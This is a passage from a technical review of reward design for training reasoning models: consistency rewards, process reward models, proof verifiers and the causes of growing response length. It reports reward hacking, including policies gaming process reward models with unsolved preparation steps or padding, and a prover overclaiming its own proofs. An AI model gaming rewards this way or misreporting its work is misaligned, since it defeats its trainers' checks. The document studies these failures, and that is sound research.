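Huang and colleagues turned their shuffling test into a reward and called the method ACRE (Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning). During training, the model answers each question twice from the same chain of thought, with the options shuffled the second time. The pair of answers receives a bonus on top of the usual reward. The totals below include 1 point for a correct first answer but exclude formatting and length.

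| The two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 | 2 |
| Different, first correct | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Different, second correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Different, both wrong | 0 | 0 |

A response with sound reasoning but a wrong first answer receives 0.9, whereas an outcome reward would give it 0. The penalty for an unstable correct answer is only 0.1. In a group of four responses with totals of 2, 1.9, 0.3 and 0, the first two get nearly equal advantages, +1.05 and +0.94. The penalty matters mainly when every first answer is correct. With totals of 2, 2, 2 and 1.9, GRPO magnifies the difference and gives the unstable response an advantage of −1.73.

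With ACRE, the answer followed from the reasoning chain 87.5% of the time on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, compared with 81.3% and 79.7% with ordinary GRPO. Both shares were slightly higher than before reinforcement learning. After shuffling, the model kept its answer on 74.6% of MMVU questions, up from 49.8%, but on only 29.6% of VideoMME questions and 17.3% of TempCompass questions. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.7% on video and from 58.3% to 59.8% on mathematics, while computing time increased by 24%.

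The accuracy gain on video is less certain than the gain in consistency. It came mostly from MMVU, the benchmark Huang and colleagues also used to choose the bonus sizes. When they raised the 0.9 to 1, so that unstable correct answers were no longer penalised, the model still scored 64.5% on MMVU, compared with 65.6% with the chosen setting and 60.8% with ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement on MMVU therefore seems not to depend on penalising unstable answers.

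### Continuing from a shortened chain

Wang, Xu and colleagues' method, self-consistency sampling, tests whether a chain leads reliably to one answer. The algorithm cuts off the end of the chain, adds slight noise to the image and has the model finish the response several times. The best settings kept about 80% of the chain and sampled four continuations. The bonus is

c × (N − number of different answers) ÷ N

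where N is the number of continuations and c sets the bonus's weight. With four continuations and c = 1, four identical answers earn 0.75, two different answers among the four earn 0.5, and four different answers earn nothing. The method rests on the assumption that a correct chain always leads to the same answer, while an incorrect one leads to several. The bonus itself doesn't depend on whether the shared answer is right, which only the ordinary correctness reward checks.

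Wang and colleagues report that the bonus raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by up to 7.7 points. The largest gain, from 57.8% to 65.5%, came with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. That baseline was weak, since RLOO without the bonus did worse than simple fine-tuning (58.6%). With GRPO, the bonus raised accuracy by 0.9 points, from 63.6% to 64.5%.

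People also checked 100 correct answers per benchmark against published solutions. The share with unfaithful reasoning fell from 25.0% to 21.2% on average, and from 64% to 56% on MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark. These figures compare the model before and after training with the bonus, so they don't show how much of the improvement would have come from training without it.

### Scoring agreement with a separate model

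The consistency reward in Cao and colleagues' CORA is the probability that a reasoning chain supports its answer, as estimated by a small text classifier. The researchers fine-tuned this classifier on a sample of the training responses that GPT-5 had labelled. It agreed with GPT-5's labels on 97% of held-out puzzle responses but only 81% of mathematics responses. Because the classifier takes only text as input, it can't check whether the chain describes the image correctly.

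CORA calculates two advantages within each group and then combines them:

A = α × (advantage for correctness and format) + β × (advantage for consistency)

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, α was 1 and β was 0.05 on spatial questions and 0.5 on mathematics and puzzles. The table shows why they kept the two apart. Each cell gives accuracy and then the share of inconsistent responses. (It leaves out MathVision, where the published inconsistency figures contradict one another.)

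| Benchmark | Ordinary reward | CORA | Rewards added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.8% / 8.1% | 78.2% / 7.4% | 76.1% / 1.2% |
| MathVista | 67.9% / 9.9% | 69.3% / 6.5% | 68.1% / 0.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% / 16.3% | 76.6% / 3.4% | 75.3% / 0.6% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% / 12.5% | 31.8% / 2.5% | 30.8% / 3.3% |

Adding the rewards together nearly eliminated inconsistency on three benchmarks, but accuracy also fell below the ordinary reward's on three. Cao and colleagues explain that late in training, the responses in a group are often all equally correct and differ only in consistency. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies these differences until they determine the whole update. With separate advantages, β limits the influence of these differences.

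Smaller models benefited less. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, the 2-billion-parameter model became slightly less accurate and its inconsistency rose from 96.6% to 99.1%. On MathVista, the 3-billion-parameter model's inconsistency rose from 10.1% to 15.1%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write empty or incomplete reasoning, so there is little for a consistency reward to assess.

### Ranking the correct responses

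Jia and colleagues compare correct responses with one another. Their groupwise ranking reward leaves wrong answers at 0 and has a judge model rank all the correct responses to a question in one pass, with ties allowed. A response's raw score is

(responses ranked below it + ½ × responses tied with it) ÷ (correct responses − 1)

The algorithm subtracts the average raw score from each response's raw score and adds the result to the 1 point for a correct answer. Suppose four of eight responses (A, B, C and D) are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last.

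| Response | Raw score | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Each wrong response | – | 0 | −0.89 | −1 |

Training no longer reinforces D, which has the right answer but the weakest reasoning. Unlike an outcome reward, the ranking also provides a signal when all eight responses are correct.

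The table compares average results across five benchmarks for models trained on the same data from the same starting point. In the single-score method, the same judge model rates each response separately.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Single scores from a judge | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
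| Groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging of the same responses four times, rewards from ranking varied 38% less than those from single scores. The method of converting ranks to points made little difference, since all four versions left between 53.2% and 54.7% of responses both correct and consistent. On open-ended questions, ranking and the ordinary reward produced the same accuracy, 44.7%, but ranking cut overall inconsistency from 14.7% to 2.8%.

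The training data also made a large difference. Training with the ordinary outcome reward on text-only GSM8K problems reduced inconsistency on the visual benchmarks from 5.0% to 3.4% and raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.0%. In the same comparison, training on image questions resulted in 8.2% inconsistency, far below the 19% in the main experiment. An outcome reward evidently doesn't always increase inconsistency, and the size of the increase varies between runs.

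### Scoring the steps

A chain can agree with its answer and still contain an invalid step. Process reward models address this by scoring each step, usually without the reference passage that FSPO needs. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores when choosing among finished solutions, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the expected sum of the step scores instead, as Pan and colleagues explain, and a sum lets high-scoring steps make up for a bad one.

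Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this as the main reason that policies learn to exploit process reward models. Their method, PURE, values a response by its weakest step. Every step up to and including the weakest receives the weakest step's score as credit, and every later step receives 0. The example below compares PURE with ordinary summing, where a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

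| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation correctly | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2. Makes an algebra mistake | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3. Substitutes the result correctly | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

By summing, the flawed solution is worth 0.9, more than a sound but plain solution with three steps at +0.2. Even the mistake has positive credit, because a good step follows it. By the weakest step, the flawed solution is worth −0.5 and the sound one +0.2. (The algorithm then compares these credits with those of other responses. It also uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores more weight.)

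In one of Cheng and colleagues' training examples, the first three of nine steps only prepare the solution. Summing rewards gave these steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while every step of the actual solution received negative credit. Models trained this way learned to write the preparation without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost immediately. With weakest-step credit, a process reward model alone matched the results of verifiable rewards with about 30% as many training steps. Adding 10% verifiable rewards produced the best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 82.5% on the 2023 AMC and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

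The same example shows a weakness that Cheng and colleagues don't mention, which is that one wrongly flagged step is enough for the weakest-step rule to discourage a correct solution. The problem is to rotate one complex number around another by 45 degrees. The model's answer, 6 − 5i, is right, and so are the printed steps. The rotation turns √2 − 3√2i into 4 − 2i, and adding back the centre, 2 − 3i, gives the answer. Yet the process reward model gave four steps negative scores, so the rule discouraged the solution. If a process reward model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, a sound solution of twenty steps has only a 36% chance of getting no flags. Cheng and colleagues also trained their process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' dataset, which has many doubtful labels.

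PURE didn't remove every exploit. Some policies learned to write responses with one step or none. In other runs, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and these made training collapse within five updates.

In Jia and colleagues' multimodal experiment, a process reward model with access to the images helped little. It kept the share of correct but inconsistent answers to 2.3%, but accuracy was only 49.1%, almost the same as before training and 4.5 points lower than with the ordinary reward. They attribute this result to the policy's responses drifting away from those the process reward model had learned to judge. Because they averaged the step scores, the experiment doesn't show how scoring by the weakest step would have performed.

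In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid using a learned judge during training. They collect correct solutions from several models and use GPT-5.2 to extract the intermediate results that the solutions share, an average of 7.6 per training problem. A program checks the policy's response for these results. One version of the reward gives half for the right answer and half for the share of intermediate results found, so a wrong answer with five of seven results earns 0.36. Another version gives full marks for any correct answer and uses the intermediate results only when the answer is wrong, so a correct answer reached by luck still earns full marks. The check is also only a rough guide to correctness. For the four models they tested, the share of expected results found was 17 to 34 percentage points higher in correct responses than in wrong ones.

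### Training a proof verifier

Training on proofs requires a judge of the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

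This reward had the same defect as an outcome reward. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, again using experts' ratings as the target. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Some of that gain may have come from the analyses adapting to what the meta-verifier rates highly.

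The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model. At first this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. To change that, the team had it assess each proof after writing it, and set the reward to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the self-assessment

If the written self-assessment is of top quality, the rewards are as follows.

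| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that admits its proof failed earns some reward, but much less than it would for a correct proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix the errors before finishing.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any problems the verifier reported. The confirmed results became new training labels for the verifier, and in the last two rounds these labels replaced human labelling entirely.

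Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a very large search at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. They show that a learned verifier can support training on proofs, but they do not isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

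### Keeping to one language and one answer

DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's chain of thought in one language was much simpler. On an English question, a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 earned 0.9. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people found the chains easier to read. The reward measures only the language used, so a badly reasoned chain written entirely in English still earns 1.0.

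In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained an audio model on several wordings of each question with the same correct answer, but gave it no extra reward for answering them all alike. ACRE comes closer to such a reward, although it changes only the order of the answer options. Huang and colleagues suggest using paraphrases in the same way but leave this to future work. A reward for consistency alone would be easy to exploit, because a model could earn it by answering yes to every question, so the reward would also have to depend on correctness.

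Fan and colleagues reward agreement between the chain and the answer, but they measure it by shared words. A chain that rejects "violin" shares as many words with the answer "violin" as one that supports it. The formula also divides the overlap by the size of the larger text. If the chain has 100 distinct words and the answer has three, the answer's part of the reward cannot exceed 0.03, and the easiest way to raise it is to write a shorter chain.

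### Coherent reasoning that is wrong

Judges that are better than word counts can still give high scores to reasoning that is coherent but wrong. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that deleting the problem statement barely affected the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions, while changing the numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning affected them a great deal. Such a model would probably give a high score to a careful solution of the wrong problem. Jia and colleagues' judge has a related limitation. It is given the responses without the image, so it may give a higher score to a fluent account of something the image doesn't show.

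Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer can also make wrong answers more consistent without correcting them. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini, inconsistency on the spatial benchmark fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%. The share of responses whose reasoning agreed with a wrong answer rose from 19.0% to 22.1%. Their own classifier did better on PuzzleVQA, where it raised the share of correct, consistent responses from 62.6% under the ordinary reward to 73.6%, and the share of wrong, consistent ones only from 21.0% to 22.7%.

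Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models can learn to write convincing reasoning steps that have no real connection to how they reached the answer.

Most of the measured gains in consistency also depend on model judges' assessments. For CORA, GPT-5 both labelled the data for the classifier and evaluated the trained models, so errors in its judgment could have shaped the training and gone unnoticed in the test. Human checks are rarer and smaller. When experts checked 50 responses per benchmark, ACRE's answers followed from the reasoning chain in only four more responses than ordinary GRPO's on MathVista and two more on MMVU.

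## How rewards make responses longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer throughout training, even though its reward did not depend on length. Researchers have proposed three explanations for growth like this. Learned reward models may give longer responses higher scores, though this can't account for R1-Zero, whose rewards all came from rules. The formula that turns rewards into model updates may treat long and short responses differently. Longer reasoning may also produce more correct answers, so an ordinary outcome reward would reinforce it. Experiments support all three explanations, but no experiment shows how much each contributes to a particular model's response length.

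### Preferences learned by reward models

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that much of the reward gained by training chat models on human preferences came from longer responses rather than better ones. *λ-GRPO* (2025) repeats that finding and describes a strong length bias as almost universal in current training methods. Developers have tried to remove the preference for longer responses from their data, as DeepSeek did for R1's helpfulness model.

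These efforts can go too far, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* by testing five reward models on GSM8K. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

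All five models were biased, but not all in the same direction. The oldest, which uses the DeBERTa architecture, did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually picked the correct one when it was padded, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalised padding and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Part of that penalty could be deserved, because padding may have made some solutions worse in ways other than length.

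To remove the bias, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded solutions and over short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation vector for a response, the corrected model computes its score from

h − (p · h) p

This reduced the bias in both directions. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models it rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected for a model that had penalised length. Average accuracy across the five fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. But Fein and colleagues only selected among finished responses, so these results don't show how a corrected reward model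 would change the length of a policy's responses during training.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares policies trained from the same base model. The table shows the average length of their replies to the general requests in AlpacaEval.

| Reward and training prompts | Tokens |
|---|---|
| No training | 668 |
| Verifiable rewards | 434–440 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 400 |
| Reward model, web prompts | 528 |
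| Reward model, mathematics and chat | 665 |
| Reward model, chat | 729 |

Only the last run produced longer replies than the base model. With mathematics prompts, training with the reward model led to even shorter replies than training with verifiable rewards, so the choice of prompts strongly affected length. On MATH-500, reply lengths stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, near the base model's 466. The judge model's ratings suggest that the extra length in chat was not mostly padding. On a second chat benchmark, adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the runs with open-ended prompts by less than three points and left their order unchanged.

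A rubric can favour longer responses even when none of its criteria concern length, because a longer response has more chances to meet them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an audio model with a rubric reward and no length penalty, and its reasoning kept getting longer. When they rewarded only correct answers, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

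Even a formatting rule can make responses longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers the training of a trillion-parameter model, reports that a loose rule about tags led the model to add meaningless text to the end of its responses, which grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Rewarding only properly terminated responses prevented this.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO's formula averages over the Lᵢ tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by Lᵢ favours long wrong answers over short ones. With an advantage of −1, it pushes each token of a 500-token error down by 0.002, but each token of a 5,000-token error by only 0.0002. Among correct answers, the short ones get the stronger push upwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses was a side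 effect of this division, though many people had taken it as a sign of developing skills such as self-reflection.

The problem is older than GRPO. The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) doesn't divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined do. The researchers suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of equal length and the division does no harm.

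Their corrected version, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant such as the token limit. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version. At first, length and reward rose together in both runs. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

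*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller measurement that fits the prediction about wrong answers. During GRPO training, wrong answers to 100 GSM8K questions grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed near 212.

The argument predicts longer wrong answers more clearly than longer answers overall. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong responses.

| Response | Advantage | Advantage ÷ length |
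|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.002 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.002 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0002 |

The two short responses cancel out, and so do the two long ones, so GRPO doesn't push length up or down overall in this example. It does so only if correct and wrong responses differ in length, or if something removes more of one kind than the other.

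In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues at the company Meituan (2026) also consider GRPO roughly balanced. They compared it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which applies the clip to whole responses instead of single tokens. With the usual settings, GSPO discards more wrong responses than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. When the team trained a vision model with each method, keeping everything else the same, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

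The Meituan team then multiplied each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. Average response length rose from 2,611 tokens with GSPO to 3,940 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy also rose, from 37.3% to 41.3% across four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and from 68.0% to 80.0% across two years of the AIME for the larger.

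Removing the division restrained length in one set of experiments and increased it in another. Both results make sense if the effect depends on whether correct or wrong responses dominate the update. The results are good evidence that the formula affects length, but not that it always makes responses longer.

### Giving every token the same weight

A popular alternative comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and two universities. DAPO adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens:

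J = (1/Σᵢ Lᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ) Aᵢ )

Under the token-level rule, a token in a 5,000-token wrong response counts as much as one in a 500-token wrong response. The DAPO team wanted the model to learn more from good long solutions and to penalise bad long ones properly, since very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words. The rule raised the score on the 2024 AIME by only one point, from 41% to 42%, in a series of changes that took it from 30% to 50%. The team kept it mainly because training became more stable and response length grew more "healthily".

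*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out a drawback of weighting tokens equally within a group. If four correct responses have 1,000 tokens each and four wrong ones have 3,000 each, the wrong ones contribute 12,000 of the 16,000 tokens and therefore 75% of the weight. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance because it also weights tokens this way.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that token-level averaging consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, without necessarily improving accuracy. *Ring-Zero* also attributes continued growth in response length to token-level averaging, because longer sequences receive more credit. That explanation is incomplete, because long wrong responses also receive a larger total penalty. But GRPO favors short correct answers over long ones, and token-level averaging removes that preference, which could explain why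 responses get longer when most answers are correct.

### Negative rewards and the decision to stop

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trace length growth to wrong answers in a different way. They start with PPO, which passes the final reward back to earlier tokens in weakened form. A token k places before the end receives λᵏ of it, where λ is usually 0.95. Over a long response these shares add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20, whatever the length. Averaged over T tokens, the advantage is then roughly

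R ÷ [T(1 − λ)]

where R is the final reward minus the reward that PPO's second network predicted. If R is −0.5, the average is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. The longer response has a smaller loss, so, they argue, training favours it.

As a test, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss makes responses longer. But the loss is averaged over the tokens of a response, so it would have fallen whatever made the responses grow. The theorem also assumes that R stays negative. Once the second network has learned to predict −0.5, R is zero and the pressure towards longer responses disappears.

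They dispute the explanation behind Dr. GRPO, noting that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. But their own result for PPO depends on averaging over the response, which Liu and colleagues identified as an error in the open-source code, so the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests.

Their explanation for GRPO doesn't depend on the division. A negative advantage makes every token of a response less likely, including the special token that ends it, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point. Rewarding a correct answer makes stopping more likely. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which fits either explanation.

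GRPO behaved differently from PPO on four problems the model could not solve. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model affected training, and responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

If failure lengthens responses, further training on problems the model can sometimes solve should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues trained two distilled models with PPO on eight such problems, with no reward for brevity. Average length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They report that average accuracy rose slightly, but the whole gain came from a multiple-choice science test, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. These models had also learned their long style by imitation, so the result shows that training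 can remove excess length but doesn't show what caused it.

### When longer reasoning earns more reward

DeepSeek's researchers associated R1-Zero's longer responses with its growing ability to solve hard problems. If they were right, cutting the reasoning short should reduce accuracy, and responses should get longer mostly on questions the model hasn't mastered. Responses should also keep getting longer under an unbiased formula, but only while the reward is still rising.

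The Dr. GRPO experiment supports the last prediction. Even with both divisions removed, responses got longer while the reward rose. Useful reasoning probably accounts for some of that growth, but the extra growth under GRPO looks more like an artefact.

Rewards can also shorten responses when shorter ones score higher. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of two models fell during training on programming problems. Early responses had often repeated themselves and used up the token budget before reaching an answer, so shorter ones may have succeeded more often. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a reward based on the log-probability of the reference answer. Early in training, longer chains of thought received lower rewards, and the chains became shorter. Their length later recovered in mathematics, but on questions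 without a verifiable answer it fell to 10 tokens and stayed there.

Harder training data can also make responses longer, but the reason is unclear. When the Meituan team added harder mathematics problems to their image questions, responses that had been shrinking under GSPO began to grow. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning the problems require. But hard problems also produce more wrong answers, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) attributes growth on hard data to the division by length, which favours longer responses until the model solves most of its questions. Training on the same data with and without the division would help separate the two explanations.

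*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses kept getting longer even on easy questions, where every response in the group was correct. The advantages in such groups are zero, so neither the reward nor the division can cause the growth through those questions. The model probably learned to write longer responses on hard problems, where words that open a new line of reasoning help it explore. The same weights produce the answers to easy questions, so the habit spreads to them, where the extra length can be wasteful.

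The problem persists in recent large models. *Ring-Zero* calls it "length inertia". As training went on, its trillion-parameter model gave longer responses to simple questions that it had answered correctly at the first attempt. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely increased the reward.

Self-reflection, often cited as the reason for the extra length, isn't a conclusive explanation either. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses that included reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

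### Does extra length improve accuracy?

Wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones, as Fatemi and colleagues measured in tokens for four models.

| Model | MATH-500, correct | MATH-500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
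| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

Hard problems take more steps and also produce more mistakes, so they would create the same pattern even if length didn't cause errors. But length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. According to studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues, it often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, and models write less on the most complex problems even when they have tokens left.

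Comparing several responses to the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty. Su and colleagues (2025) did this and found that both very short and very long responses were less often correct. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) looked at questions about images that models answered correctly without reasoning but got wrong with it. The reasoning on these questions was 1.12 to 1.41 times the average length for three models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. The models were evidently able to answer these questions, but they may have written more because they were confused, rather than become confused because they wrote more.

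Some questions have no correct answer, so more reasoning can't find one. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, allowing the model s1.1 to reason for longer didn't make it better at declining to answer such questions.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained many versions of three small models on the same data, varying mainly the strength of a length penalty, and compared accuracy with average length. In most cases accuracy rose with length, peaked, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The same pattern appeared in programming. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty did at least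 as well as the best penalised one.

The decline remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the token limit from 32,000 to 64,000, so cut-off responses don't explain it. Instead, as reasoning got longer, the most common answer across repeated attempts was correct on more problems, but a larger share of attempts gave a different answer.

Suppose a model that writes short responses solves problem A in nine of ten attempts and problem B in two of ten, and most of its wrong answers to B are the same. With longer responses, it solves A in six attempts and B in four, and its wrong answers are all different. Accuracy per attempt falls from 55% to 50%, but the most common answer is now correct on both problems instead of only on A. Longer responses can therefore help someone who samples many responses and takes the most common answer, even when each response is less likely to be correct.

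The penalty may have changed more than length, so these curves don't isolate the effect of adding tokens. The turning point also depends on the problems. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, two of the three models were still improving at the greatest lengths tested. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6% and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%.

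## Length penalties and what they cost

Accuracy often peaks at a moderate length, as Nohara and colleagues found, so a penalty on long responses could save tokens without losing correct answers. Published results range from large savings with no loss of accuracy to a clear loss on grade-school problems. Some of this variation comes from the choice of baseline. Most researchers compare the penalised model with the original, often a distilled R1 model, but reinforcement learning without a penalty also tends to make distilled R1 models more accurate and less wordy. A model given the same training without the penalty is a fairer baseline, and several studies include one.

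### Linear and relative penalties

The simplest design takes a fixed amount per token off the reward for a correct answer:

R = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

A simple length penalty gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γL, where L is the number of tokens and γ is a small constant. With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 and one of 6,000 earns 0.4. Responses to a hard question often differ in length by thousands of tokens, while responses to an easy one differ by hundreds, so the same γ has a much greater effect on hard questions.

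Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct answer with the model's other correct answers to the same question:

R = 1 − α × σ((L − mean) ÷ SD) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The mean and standard deviation (SD) are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers, α is the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. With an α of 0.4, a mean of 1,000 tokens and an SD of 500, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens is two SDs above the mean. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.88, or about 0.65. A correct answer of 500 tokens scores about 0.89, and one of average length scores 0.8. A correct answer of any length scores more than 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

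Arora and Zanette trained two distilled R1 models for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty strength of 0.1 shortened responses on MATH-500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. A strength of 0.2 shortened responses on the 2024 AIME from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Compared with training without the penalty, a strength of 0.2 cut tokens by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on the AIME, so the penalty removed the largest share of text from easy problems. At 0.4, responses shrank so fast that accuracy fell further, and Arora and Zanette suspect that the model had no time to adapt.

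They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, for a reason that applies to many other penalties. If every response in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. After the division, the shortest response has an advantage of

(α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73

The strength α cancels out, so a penalty meant to be slight has the same effect as a severe one. In training with the division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

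### Limits on length

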